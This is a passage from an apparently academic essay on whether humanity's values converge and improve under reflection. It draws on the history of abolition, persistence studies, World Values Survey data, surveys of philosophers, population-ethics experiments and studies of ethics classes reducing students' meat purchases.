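MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, but according to Wyman-McCarthy, Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the contingency of the activists' choices. MacAskill asks whether abolition was like electricity, which somebody was almost bound to adopt, or like the necktie, which spread around the world but easily might not have. He sees merit both in Eltis's view and in the view that everything depended on one campaign. The 80,000 Hours summary of an interview with Brown goes further and suggests that, if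 Brown is right, a 2023 with widespread slavery is "not so far-fetched". Brown is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*. He denies abolition was inevitable but doesn't claim it was unlikely, and he thinks nobody can know how history would have gone otherwise.

This account may also give British campaigners too much credit. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that MacAskill treats moral change as the cause of abolition and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. Haiti is a serious problem for Brown's claim about British influence, because enslaved people there rebelled in 1791 and won their freedom by force. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, ten years before the London society was founded. According to a review on the history site Bunk, Manisha Sinha's *The Slave's Cause* traces two waves of abolitionism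 over 300 years. Opposition to slavery therefore had more than one source, but its victories could be undone. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon reversed this eight years later.

### What would happen in a second run

If Huemer is right, a second run of history would probably end in abolition too, though perhaps much later. If abolition depended on wage labour, it would probably follow industrialisation, but people might keep slaves for work that industry didn't change, such as domestic service. MacAskill points out that enslaved people in ancient Greece even worked in banking and the civil service. If liberal ideas were the main cause, abolition would depend on whether those ideas arose and became influential again. On the view that makes abolition most contingent, a few changes in the 1780s could have delayed it for generations or prevented it.

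A delay of generations matters less if people have ten thousand years, because an event that is highly contingent over decades can be almost certain in the long run. Suppose that a society with slavery has a one-in-ten chance of abolishing it in any century. Its chance of doing so is only 19 per cent within 200 years, but more than 99.99 per cent within 10,000 years.

The calculation assumes that slavery never comes back. If a society without slavery also has a one-in-ten chance of reintroducing it each century, it will be free of slavery only about half the time, however long people wait. If the chance of reintroduction is one in a hundred, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. Over a long reflection, the chance of losing good values therefore matters as much as the chance of gaining them. (New technologies that could make values permanent would change the calculation, because whatever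 people believed at that point might never change again.)

The record gives some reason to worry about reversals. Chinese rulers repeatedly restricted or abolished slavery, but it kept returning until its final abolition in 1909. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, long after Germans had come to regard free labour as normal, and the Soviet camps held about six million people in 1946. Both systems ended within decades, but Germany's ended because it lost the war, and Germans might not have reformed it themselves.

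Brown's account also supports the externalist worry that people may learn what is right without changing what they do. If he is right, many people in the eighteenth century knew slavery was wrong but carried on as before, until political reasons and personal ambitions led some of them to act. A long period of reflection, however, would give people many more chances to find such reasons.

### Judging the past by present values

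In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three explanations for why values have become more alike. None of them gives much reason to expect further moral progress.

Liberal values may have spread through a single historical process that could have spread different values instead. If the industrial revolution had begun in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian.

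Liberal values may instead suit industrial and post-industrial economies, perhaps because societies that hold them become richer. In that case, the trend towards liberal values could stop when the economy changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which AI does all the work and human labour has no economic value, so a society would no longer gain by educating its people and letting them choose their jobs.

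The third explanation is pressure to conform, which globalisation increases because countries want to trade and avoid war. The Mormon Church's turn against polygamy in 1890 is a small example. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite Germany and Japan, which embraced democracy after losing the Second World War, and the countries that abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to. In all these cases the pressure came first, but later generations sincerely held the new values. Sincere agreement today is therefore weak evidence that anyone reasoned their way to it. Pressure can also spread correct values, and few people think worse of abolition because the Royal Navy enforced it.

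Even the claim that values have improved is suspect, because people judge the past by values that they inherited from it. Any history of moral change ends at the values of the present, so people who hold those values will see it as progress. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, historians might describe a long advance towards collective discipline, and they would be as confident as Huemer.

Huemer has a partial answer, much like de Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply to Street. Liberalism opposes the group loyalty that evolution and culture encourage, so it looks more like the correction of a bias than another bias. But this doesn't show that people have corrected all their biases, or even the worst ones.

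Anyone who judges history by a specific moral theory can also find decline. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, for a totalist, the fall in family size over the past two centuries may have been an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. Most readers will find this complaint strange, which partly supports the point, because modern people take smaller families for granted.

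Factory farming is a more troubling example, since you don't have to be a totalist to object to it. It did not exist in 1900. By 2025, according to the Forethought essay, farmers were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals in factory farms, and people now kill about 200 million chickens a day. Over the same period, as Ord observed, concern for animals was growing. Huemer says it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but his definition of liberalism covers only persons, so the treatment of chickens doesn't count against the trend.

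MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of chickens to argue that even a reliable source of moral progress may not address every problem. Workers, women and colonised peoples improved their position by protesting, striking and organising. Hopster also thinks that groups demanding their due have driven moral change more often than experts solving moral puzzles. Chickens can't protest, strike or organise, and neither can people who don't exist yet. Companies might design digital minds to enjoy servitude and never complain. Many of the questions a long reflection would have to answer concern beings like these.

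Abolition suggests that others can sometimes speak for the victims. Enslaved people resisted and wrote powerfully about their lives, but Brown says the British campaigners hardly ever asked them what they wanted. Advocates for animals could succeed in a similar way. Brown draws a parallel with eating meat, which he believes people know is cruel but do anyway because it is normal. If he is right, people already have the relevant moral insight, as many Britons did about slavery. But the slave trade's opponents could at least point out that its victims were human beings, and the victims could eventually vote, testify and write their own histories, whereas animals will always depend on someone else's goodwill.

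### Very old influences on present values

If past events still shape people's values after centuries, a long reflection will start from some values that people hold by historical accident. Economists have tried to measure such effects in persistence studies.

Nunn (2011), in *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa’s Slave Trades*, puts the number of people taken between 1400 and 1913 at about 12.7 million for the transatlantic slave trade and 1.1 million for the Indian Ocean trade. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, compared records of how many people these two trades took from each ethnic group with survey answers from about 20,000 people in 17 African countries. Respondents rated their trust in neighbours from 0 to 3. When a group had lost roughly 2.7 times as many people for the size of its land, its members' trust in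 neighbours was about 0.16 points lower. One possible reason is that people sometimes sold neighbours and relatives to traders, so parents had reason to teach their children suspicion.

The slave trade might not have caused the distrust, because traders may have found it easier to raid groups that already distrusted one another. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore estimated its effect using how far from the coast a respondent's ancestors had lived. This distance affected how often traders raided a group but, they argue, shouldn't otherwise affect trust today once we account for where the respondent lives now. They again found a negative effect on trust. They then studied people who had moved away from their ancestors' land, and found that most of the effect came from what people carried with them, such as beliefs and norms, rather than from where they lived.

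In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that plough farming led people to think women belonged at home. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so men did most of the farming in plough societies. In countries whose people all descend from plough users, the share of women in the workforce is about 15 percentage points lower than in comparable countries with no such ancestry. To check that the plough was the cause, they compared places by whether their soil and climate suited crops that benefited most from ploughing, such as wheat, and again found the effect. The children of immigrants from plough societies also hold less equal views about gender than other immigrants' children raised in the same country.

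The economic historian Morgan Kelly doubts many such results, because places near one another tend to be alike in many ways. If slave raids and mistrust both vary smoothly across a map, they may match by chance. Suppose a study covers 185 ethnic groups and finds a correlation of 0.3. If the groups are independent, the chance of a correlation that strong when no real relationship exists is less than one in 10,000. If neighbouring groups are so similar that they amount to only about 20 independent cases, the chance is about one in five.

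In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly re-examined 25 studies, allowing for broad geographical patterns. The plough effect shrank to 41 per cent of its original size, and the mistrust effect to 13 per cent, the second-lowest figure of all. Two other studies kept their full effect, so the method doesn't make every result disappear.

The economist Hans-Joachim Voth questioned such criticisms in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020) and concluded that persistence is real, although he conceded that researchers sometimes credit the wrong cause or search their data until something looks significant. In *Persistence* (2021), Sevilla replicated and extended seven studies, including these two, and found "moderate evidence" that long-term effects pass from parents to children. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay's review, *Colonial Persistence* (2025), finds that the slave trade and several colonial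 policies still have measurable effects, but that many colonial interventions had no lasting effect.

Later work also suggests that the effects vary by place and time. Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen report that the slave trade's effect on trust comes mostly from areas that suit the tsetse fly, which spreads disease. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* notes that whether researchers find any effect can depend on when they measure the outcome, since an old influence may fade and later return.

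The plough result therefore looks moderately strong and the mistrust result much weaker. Even at full size, an effect of 0.16 points on a four-step scale means that other causes explain most differences in trust. The studies also describe people living ordinary lives, few of whom set out to examine the values they had inherited. A woman who learns that her views on gender may come from her ancestors' use of the plough might revise them. Inherited values are a harder problem for a long reflection when nobody thinks to look for their origins, or when people examine them and decide to keep them.

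### One history, many countries

The statistician Francis Galton raised a famous earlier version of Kelly's objection in the 1880s. After the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in hundreds of societies, Galton asked how many of them had copied one another. If one society copied a custom from another, the two are not independent evidence for an explanation of that custom.

Galton's question also applies to abolition. Suppose that an independent society has a 90 per cent chance of abolishing slavery by now if reflection reliably leads people to reject it, and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. One abolition is three times as likely on the first theory as on the second, and ten independent abolitions would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely. Nearly 200 countries now ban slavery, but if most of them acted under British influence, their abolitions provide evidence far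 closer to that of one independent case than of ten. Haiti and Vermont add some evidence, though they were not fully independent either, because ideas from the same revolutionary period circulated on both sides of the Atlantic.

A single history, however detailed, can establish which moral outcomes are possible, but not how often each would occur if history started again. People have given up a practice that was making them rich, and their descendants have come to find it unthinkable. People have also continued for generations to do what many of them knew was wrong, and whole states have returned to forced labour after abandoning it.

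## Surveys of the public and of moral philosophers

The historical record follows a single sequence of events, but surveys allow comparisons between countries at the same date, and between the public and people who study ethics for a living. They can help show whether the world's values are converging and how far ordinary people's views are from those of moral theorists. However, surveys record present opinions, often formed in a few seconds, and people might answer differently after long reflection. The results therefore describe where a long reflection would start and give only indirect evidence of where it would end.

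### The World Values Survey

Most research on the first question uses the World Values Survey, which has covered about 450,000 people in 105 countries over seven waves since 1981. Interviewers ask, for instance, whether divorce or euthanasia can be justified, how much people trust their churches, and which qualities children should learn at home.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used the survey to argue that economic development changes values in a predictable direction. He thought that people who grow up poor or in danger put survival and obedience first, while people who grow up secure care more about autonomy and self-expression. His co-author, Christian Welzel, called the values of secure people "emancipative" and argued that these values lead people to demand democracy. Inglehart and Welzel drew a map that places each country on two scales, one from traditional to secular values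 and the other from survival to self-expression. The 2023 version sorts countries into eight groups, according to *Cultural values and digital gap*, and the African-Islamic group scores high on both traditional and survival values.

If correct, this account is encouraging for a long reflection, because the world would presumably be rich and safe by then, and people everywhere might come to share emancipative values before any philosopher had persuaded them. But the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt thought each society would become modern in its own way, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that old religious and civilisational divisions would deepen after the Cold War.

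### Divergence between countries

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested these predictions with answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in more than one wave. They put the answers to the 40 values questions asked in every wave on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured the spread of the country averages with the standard deviation. If three countries move from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the standard deviation triples although the overall average stays the same.

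The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on tolerance of individual choices. Between the first wave and the last, it rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of teaching children obedience. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

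These are the most extreme cases. Averaged over all 40 questions, the standard deviation rose by only about 0.004 per wave, or roughly 0.024 from the first wave to the seventh. The survey also covered far fewer countries at the start, which could make the early spread look too small. But the general trend remained when Jackson and Medvedev looked only at the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves, and when they corrected statistically for similarities between neighbouring countries (Galton's problem).

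Wealth had different effects in different places. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Over those years, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. In Europe, richer countries had values further from the world's median. Jackson and Medvedev found no such link in Asia or Africa, though they had fewer countries to study there.

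Hong Kong and Canada did move in the same direction, however, and a gap can widen for decades between two countries that are heading for the same place. Suppose that acceptance of divorce follows an S-shaped curve in one country, and exactly the same curve 20 years later in another:

| Year | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| 20 | 27% | 5% | 22 points |
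| 40 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 60 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 80 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

If two countries' values diverged dramatically for 40 years and later converged, a survey of only those 40 years would not show that they eventually agreed. The World Values Survey covers about 40 years, and the divergence it measures has slowed. Values differed more across a fixed group of 33 countries in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

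But a simple delay can't explain everything. Pakistan moved away from Australia on obedience instead of following it, and on the seven questions with the most divergence, average answers in Asia and Africa stayed about level while those in Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved. A delay long enough to account for this is hard to distinguish from a permanent difference, at least with data that stop in 2022.

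Meanwhile, countries' values have grown more like those of their neighbours. Similar wealth was the best predictor of similar values in every wave, but geographical closeness became a stronger predictor, rising from 0.16 to 0.35 on a standardised scale. Countries with similar religions also had similar values. This resembles the two clusters in the random-walk model, where people feel a pull towards different points. A survey of Scandinavia alone would show values converging. Countries whose citizens agree with one another also tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Examples include Sweden and Norway, as well as China and Ghana, where people have agreed on quite different values.

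These findings don't prove that people who reflected together would diverge. Most respondents were living ordinary lives under different governments, schools and religions, and Jackson and Medvedev warn that the trend may be peculiar to the decades after decolonisation and the Cold War. But the findings count against the hope that trade, technology and wealth will make the world's values alike without much effort. Reflection may have to overcome forces that are still making regions' values diverge if it is to bring people together.

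### What moral philosophers believe

People who have spent years on moral arguments may agree more than the public does. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the PhilPapers surveys, have polled their profession twice. In 2009, 3,226 people responded, including students, but the published analysis uses only the 931 who taught at 99 leading departments. For the 2020 survey, they invited 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 took part (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*).

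One question was about the three main families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists think some duties and prohibitions hold even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. In 2020, 37 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism, including those who chose more than one theory. No theory was the only choice of more than a quarter of the philosophers.

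Philosophers agreed more about the status of morality, with 62 per cent supporting moral realism and 26 per cent anti-realism. If most philosophers are right, the sceptic's claim that humanity might agree on false values makes literal sense. But they were almost evenly divided over whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people (41 per cent said yes and 39 per cent no), and so over whether people who learned the moral truth would feel any motivation to act on it.

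Other answers bear on what a good future would contain. Asked what makes a life go well, 53 per cent favoured a list of several objective goods, 19 per cent the satisfaction of desires, and 13 per cent pleasure or other experiences alone. Most would therefore find a future containing only pleasure disappointing. Over half thought that someone whose brain was replaced with a digital copy would die, while 27 per cent thought that person would survive, so philosophers could disagree about whether a civilisation of uploaded minds was a triumph or the result of mass death. Some future AI systems will be conscious according to 39 per cent, while 27 per cent rejected this.

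Philosophers might be slowly working towards agreement, and two surveys eleven years apart allow a rough check. The fairest comparison uses similar departments in both years and counts only people who chose a single answer. Bourget and Chalmers also followed philosophers who had answered both times. All figures are percentages:

| View | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
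|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Other or no single theory | 32.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |

Support for moral realism rose slightly, but none of the three theories is becoming dominant. The only clear growth was in answers outside the three, partly because the 2020 form made it easier to choose several theories at once. Eleven years is too short to expect much change, since Ord and MacAskill have in mind a period of anywhere from centuries to a million years. Still, most philosophers who answered both surveys had spent the years between them working on philosophy, and they hardly changed their minds.

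In 2020, about 70 per cent of the philosophers surveyed thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Most philosophers therefore don't think good reasoning must lead everyone to the same conclusion, even though most believe in moral truth. These views are compatible because a question can have a right answer that the evidence doesn't settle.

### Whether specialists agree more

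Many of these philosophers work on logic or the mind and may have thought little about ethics. If careful study leads people to the same moral views, ethicists should agree more than their colleagues do. They do on some questions. With other answers excluded, 76 per cent of specialists in normative ethics believed that morality rests on general principles, compared with 59 per cent of other philosophers. Among the specialists, 49 per cent supported deontology, compared with 37 per cent of the rest, so specialists lean towards one theory, but about half don't accept it. Specialists and others did not differ significantly on moral realism.

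Applied ethicists seem to agree less than other philosophers about eating animals. Among philosophers outside applied ethics, 55 per cent thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products. Among applied ethicists, 41 per cent did, and the rest were divided between vegetarianism and veganism. Studying a question can reduce agreement, which is a problem for measuring the progress of a long reflection by how much people agree.

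Agreement among specialists can also come from who chooses the subject. In the philosophy of religion, 78 per cent of specialists believe in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Believers may be more likely to take up the subject, or studying it may persuade people, and the survey can't show which. The same doubt applies to ethics, where people with strong moral convictions may be more likely to become ethicists.

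Even trained philosophers' answers can depend on the order of the questions. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Bourget and Chalmers found that about 78 or 89 per cent of those who chose a side would switch the trolley, depending on which case they saw first. This was by far the largest order effect among the pairs of related questions they tested, so most answers are probably steadier. But it shows that order can affect real people's moral judgments to some extent, as the order of Marta's reading and experience affected her values.

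Philosophers agree much more on practical questions. About 82 per cent consider early abortion permissible, and 75 per cent consider capital punishment wrong. Huemer would read this as a sign that reasoning leads to liberal conclusions, but philosophers may instead have absorbed these views from the people around them. Over half of those who answered work in the United States, and most of the others work in rich Western countries, where emancipative values have been spreading among people who have never read any philosophy. A survey with as many respondents in Lagos and Karachi as in New York would help to separate the two explanations.

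### The repugnant conclusion

None of the 100 questions in the 2020 survey was about population ethics, although the subject matters enormously for what to do with the galaxies. Its best-known problem is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. As the earlier comparison with critical-level theory showed, totalism implies that a population of a trillion at welfare 1 is better than one of ten billion at 50. By the same reasoning, however wonderful the lives in a population are, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living.

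Most people's first response is to reject totalism, but a series of attractive steps leads to much the same conclusion. In the first step, a billion people at welfare 100 all rise to 101, and nine billion others are added at 10, with lives worth living. This seems no worse, since everyone who already existed is better off and nobody has a bad life. In the second step, welfare is shared equally and the total rises a little, so that all ten billion are at 20. That seems better, because it is fairer and the average has risen from 19.1. Repeating both steps raises the ten billion to 21, adds ninety billion at 2, and then puts everyone at 4. After two rounds, a hundred billion poor lives have replaced a billion superb ones, and further rounds lower welfare still more. To avoid the conclusion, one has to reject a step that looks harmless or accept that A can be better than B and B better than C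 without A being better than C.

In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Ord and MacAskill, published a joint statement called *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the conclusion, which leaves totalism among the views that an idealised theorist might hold. They did not agree that the conclusion is true, or on which theory is right, so the consensus was modest after nearly four decades of expert work on the problem.

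### What the public thinks about population

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people, nearly all Americans recruited online. In one, 474 people said how much happiness a world would need to be better than no world at all. Some imagined a world in which each person constantly feels either as if they were falling in love or as if they were being tortured, and on average they said about 75 per cent of the people would need to be happy. The others imagined that everyone has both kinds of experience, and on average they said each person would need to be happy about 75 per cent of the time.

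Some participants may have thought that torture is more intense than love, so Caviola and colleagues ran another version in which both feelings were mild and equally strong. The average answer fell to about 61 per cent, and the most common was 51 per cent, the classical utilitarian answer. Public opinion is therefore divided too. A classical utilitarian would want a world to exist if 55 per cent of its people would be happy and the rest equally unhappy, but the average respondent would not.

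Another experiment tested whether people think it is good to create happy people. Many philosophers find it intuitive that it isn't. As Jan Narveson put it, we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The public did not share this intuition. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 means no difference, 157 people gave an average of 5.1 to a world with one extra very happy person and 3.1 to a world with one extra very unhappy person. They thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy person was bad, which is close to the classical utilitarian view.

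Few members of the public seem to want as many happy people as the universe can hold, as totalists do. In one study, 789 people compared civilisations of different sizes in which everyone was equally happy or equally unhappy. Those who judged the happy ones preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion, and their typical ideal size was about a million. Some worried about crowding, although the instructions ruled it out, and participants were free to suppose that other people lived elsewhere. Either could have lowered the sizes they preferred.

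People also gave a lot of weight to average happiness. They slightly preferred a population of a thousand people at happiness 100 to one of a billion people at 50, although the larger population has 500,000 times as much total happiness. Some thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. If ten people are at −100 and an eleventh arrives at −90, the average rises to about −99, but the new person's life is terrible and nobody else's is any better. Most moral philosophers reject judging populations by their average happiness because of cases like this.

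The public and the theorists may disagree partly because the questions are hard. In an experiment that compared 4,000 people at happiness 60 with 6,000 at 40, only 47 per cent of participants recognised that the totals were equal, although those who got all the sums right still preferred the higher average. When Caviola and colleagues told some participants to think carefully instead of following their gut reaction, their answers moved towards favouring the larger total, a view that the theorists take seriously. Their average rating for the comparison between the thousand and the billion rose from 2.9 to 3.6, still short of the 4 that means the two are equally good.

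The Unjournal commissioned two reviews of the study. David Reinstein, who summarized them, called the study a strong start but wanted more work before anyone drew confident conclusions about the public's intuitions. One reason for caution is that the answers are hard to reconcile. People wanted far more happiness than suffering when they judged a whole world, but treated the two alike when they considered adding one person to it. Someone with such views would have to give up some of them on reflection, and we can't predict which ones from the survey.

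### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit thought the difference between the second and the third was much greater than the difference between the first and the second. Suppose that eight billion people are alive, and that a trillion more will live if anyone survives. Killing 99 per cent of humanity means about 7.9 billion deaths. Killing the last 1 per cent adds 80 million deaths and prevents a trillion future lives, so on a totalist view where all those lives are about equally good, it is more than a hundred times as bad as killing the first 99 per cent.

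Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities about human extinction. People thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not generally think extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left a few survivors to rebuild. They differ greatly from Ord on this point, since his plan puts avoiding extinction and other irreversible catastrophes first.

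The public's disagreement with Parfit may be shallower than it looks, because more people found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species instead of humans. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a human catastrophe focus on the immediate deaths, and nearly as many people die if 1 per cent survive as if no one does. More participants agreed with Parfit when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and people tended to find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

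## Experiments on reflection and group deliberation

Surveys mostly record opinions that people haven't reflected on for long. Experimenters can ask people to reflect or talk first and compare them with others who didn't. No experiment can do this for a century, but a short one can test some of the assumptions behind a long reflection, such as that careful thinkers give steadier answers or that people act on the arguments they accept.

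### Philosophers and the order of cases

If years of practice make moral judgement more reliable, irrelevant details should sway philosophers less than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups read pairs of moral cases. The pairs involved trolley problems, moral luck (such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody), or the difference between doing harm and failing to help. Order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as the comparison groups'.

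The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. This would explain why pushing the man in the footbridge case seems worse than diverting the trolley in the switch case. About 62 per cent of the philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the footbridge case first. This is more worrying than a change in reactions to single cases, because people following Rawls's method use principles to correct their reactions, which works badly if the principles also depend on the order of the cases.

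In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger experiment to test whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers asked a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, and to think about how they would respond to variants of each case or to different descriptions of it. This half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the other participants.

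Everyone read the switch case, and either the footbridge case or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. They rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for switching the trolley was 3.2 when people read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. The order also changed how many people gave both actions the same rating:

| Who compared the cases | Same rating, switch case first | Same rating, switch case second |
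|---|---|---|
| Everyone, footbridge and switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, trapdoor and switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists seem to have done worst, but this comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference from other philosophers could be chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no steadier than the rest. The instruction to reflect changed people's answers, since 39 per cent of those who received it rated the two actions equally, compared with 54 per cent of those who didn't. But it did not reduce the effect of order.

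A wish to be consistent may partly explain this order effect. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may feel that she has to condemn switching the trolley too, whereas someone who has already approved of switching still finds pushing horrible. Trying harder to be consistent would not remove the effect and might strengthen it, because each person would be fitting her second judgement to her first.

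Schwitzgebel and Cushman also described one choice in two ways. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Half the time, they described the same outcomes in terms of deaths, so that 600 people would die for certain under the first programme. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when they first read about lives saved, and 79 per cent when they first read about deaths. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 per cent. Most of the philosophers already knew about this effect, which is famous in psychology.

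The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers could be rational if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second case people saw, but those answers were much closer to an even split. If this reply is right, many of these philosophers made a mistake we can identify without knowing which programme is better. Most experiments on moral judgement have no such independent check, so framing experiments are unusually informative.

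Some later results are more favourable to philosophers. In the 2015 experiment, the order of the cases no longer affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, although the choice of cases did affect their views on another principle, about harming someone face to face. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports an experiment with five kinds of framing. In one case, a man can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the swimmers he would save than when it mentioned the fisherman he would kill, but moral philosophers showed no significant difference. Across all five kinds, framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, though this difference could be due to chance. In a discussion under the article,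 one of the researchers accepted that the shark result for laypeople would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

People who spend a minute and a half on a questionnaire are hardly reflecting in Ord's sense. Given more time, a philosopher would probably compare the two descriptions of the disease and see that they are equivalent. The trolley results are harder to dismiss, because the specialists had in effect been reflecting on such cases for years and their answers still depended on the order of the cases. A long reflection would have to rely on something other than experience to make judgements stable, such as having people work through the same questions in many different orders and compare their conclusions.

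### From moral arguments to lunch

As externalists warn, people might reach a conclusion and still not act on it. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, summarise a series of studies in which professional ethicists behaved no better, on average, than other professors. In a related survey, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but reported eating it about as often.

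Comparisons between professions can't show what reflection does to a person, because people choose their profession. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) addresses this problem with an experiment on 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half spent a week on the ethics of eating meat. They read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, could watch an eleven-minute film at home, and discussed the argument for 50 minutes in a small group. The other half did the same with the ethics of giving to charity. Before they saw any results, Cokelet and Singer predicted that the first group would buy less meat, and Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

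About a week later, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. To find out what the students ate, the researchers matched 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants to 495 of them. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals than snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. The effect lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading before the records ended.

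Schwitzgebel's prediction was therefore wrong, but the change was small for each student. Only one student appeared to have become a vegetarian, while many others seem to have cut back a little. Students' opinions were also only weakly related to their purchases, with a correlation of −0.13 between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat (0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect one). The researchers also sent every student a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant. Only about a third of the students used theirs, and 90 per cent of those who did bought meat or fish, whichever topic they had discussed.

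The reading for the lesson on charity argued that people should give money to the poor instead of spending it on luxuries. Students who took this lesson were slightly less inclined to say that they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who took the lesson on meat. They may have resented the criticism or realised how much the argument would require them to give up. Two similar lessons moved opinion in different ways, so it would be rash to infer from the meat lesson that moral arguments generally persuade people.

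The same team then repeated the lesson on meat with 730 students, half of whom watched the film in class. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) found that the share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 per cent before the lesson to 54 per cent a few days after it. Meat's share of purchases of at least $4.99 again fell, from 51 to 42 per cent, but not among students who hadn't taken the class. The purchase figures are less certain than those from the earlier study, because only 113 of the 730 students had usable receipts.

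The film, which includes footage from factory farms, made no detectable difference to what students believed, but it may have affected what they ate. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports that meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51 to 37 per cent among students who saw the film, and from 50 to 47 per cent among those who did not. The second drop could easily be due to chance. If this difference between the groups is real, the argument was enough to change students' minds, but they needed to see the animals before they changed their diet much.

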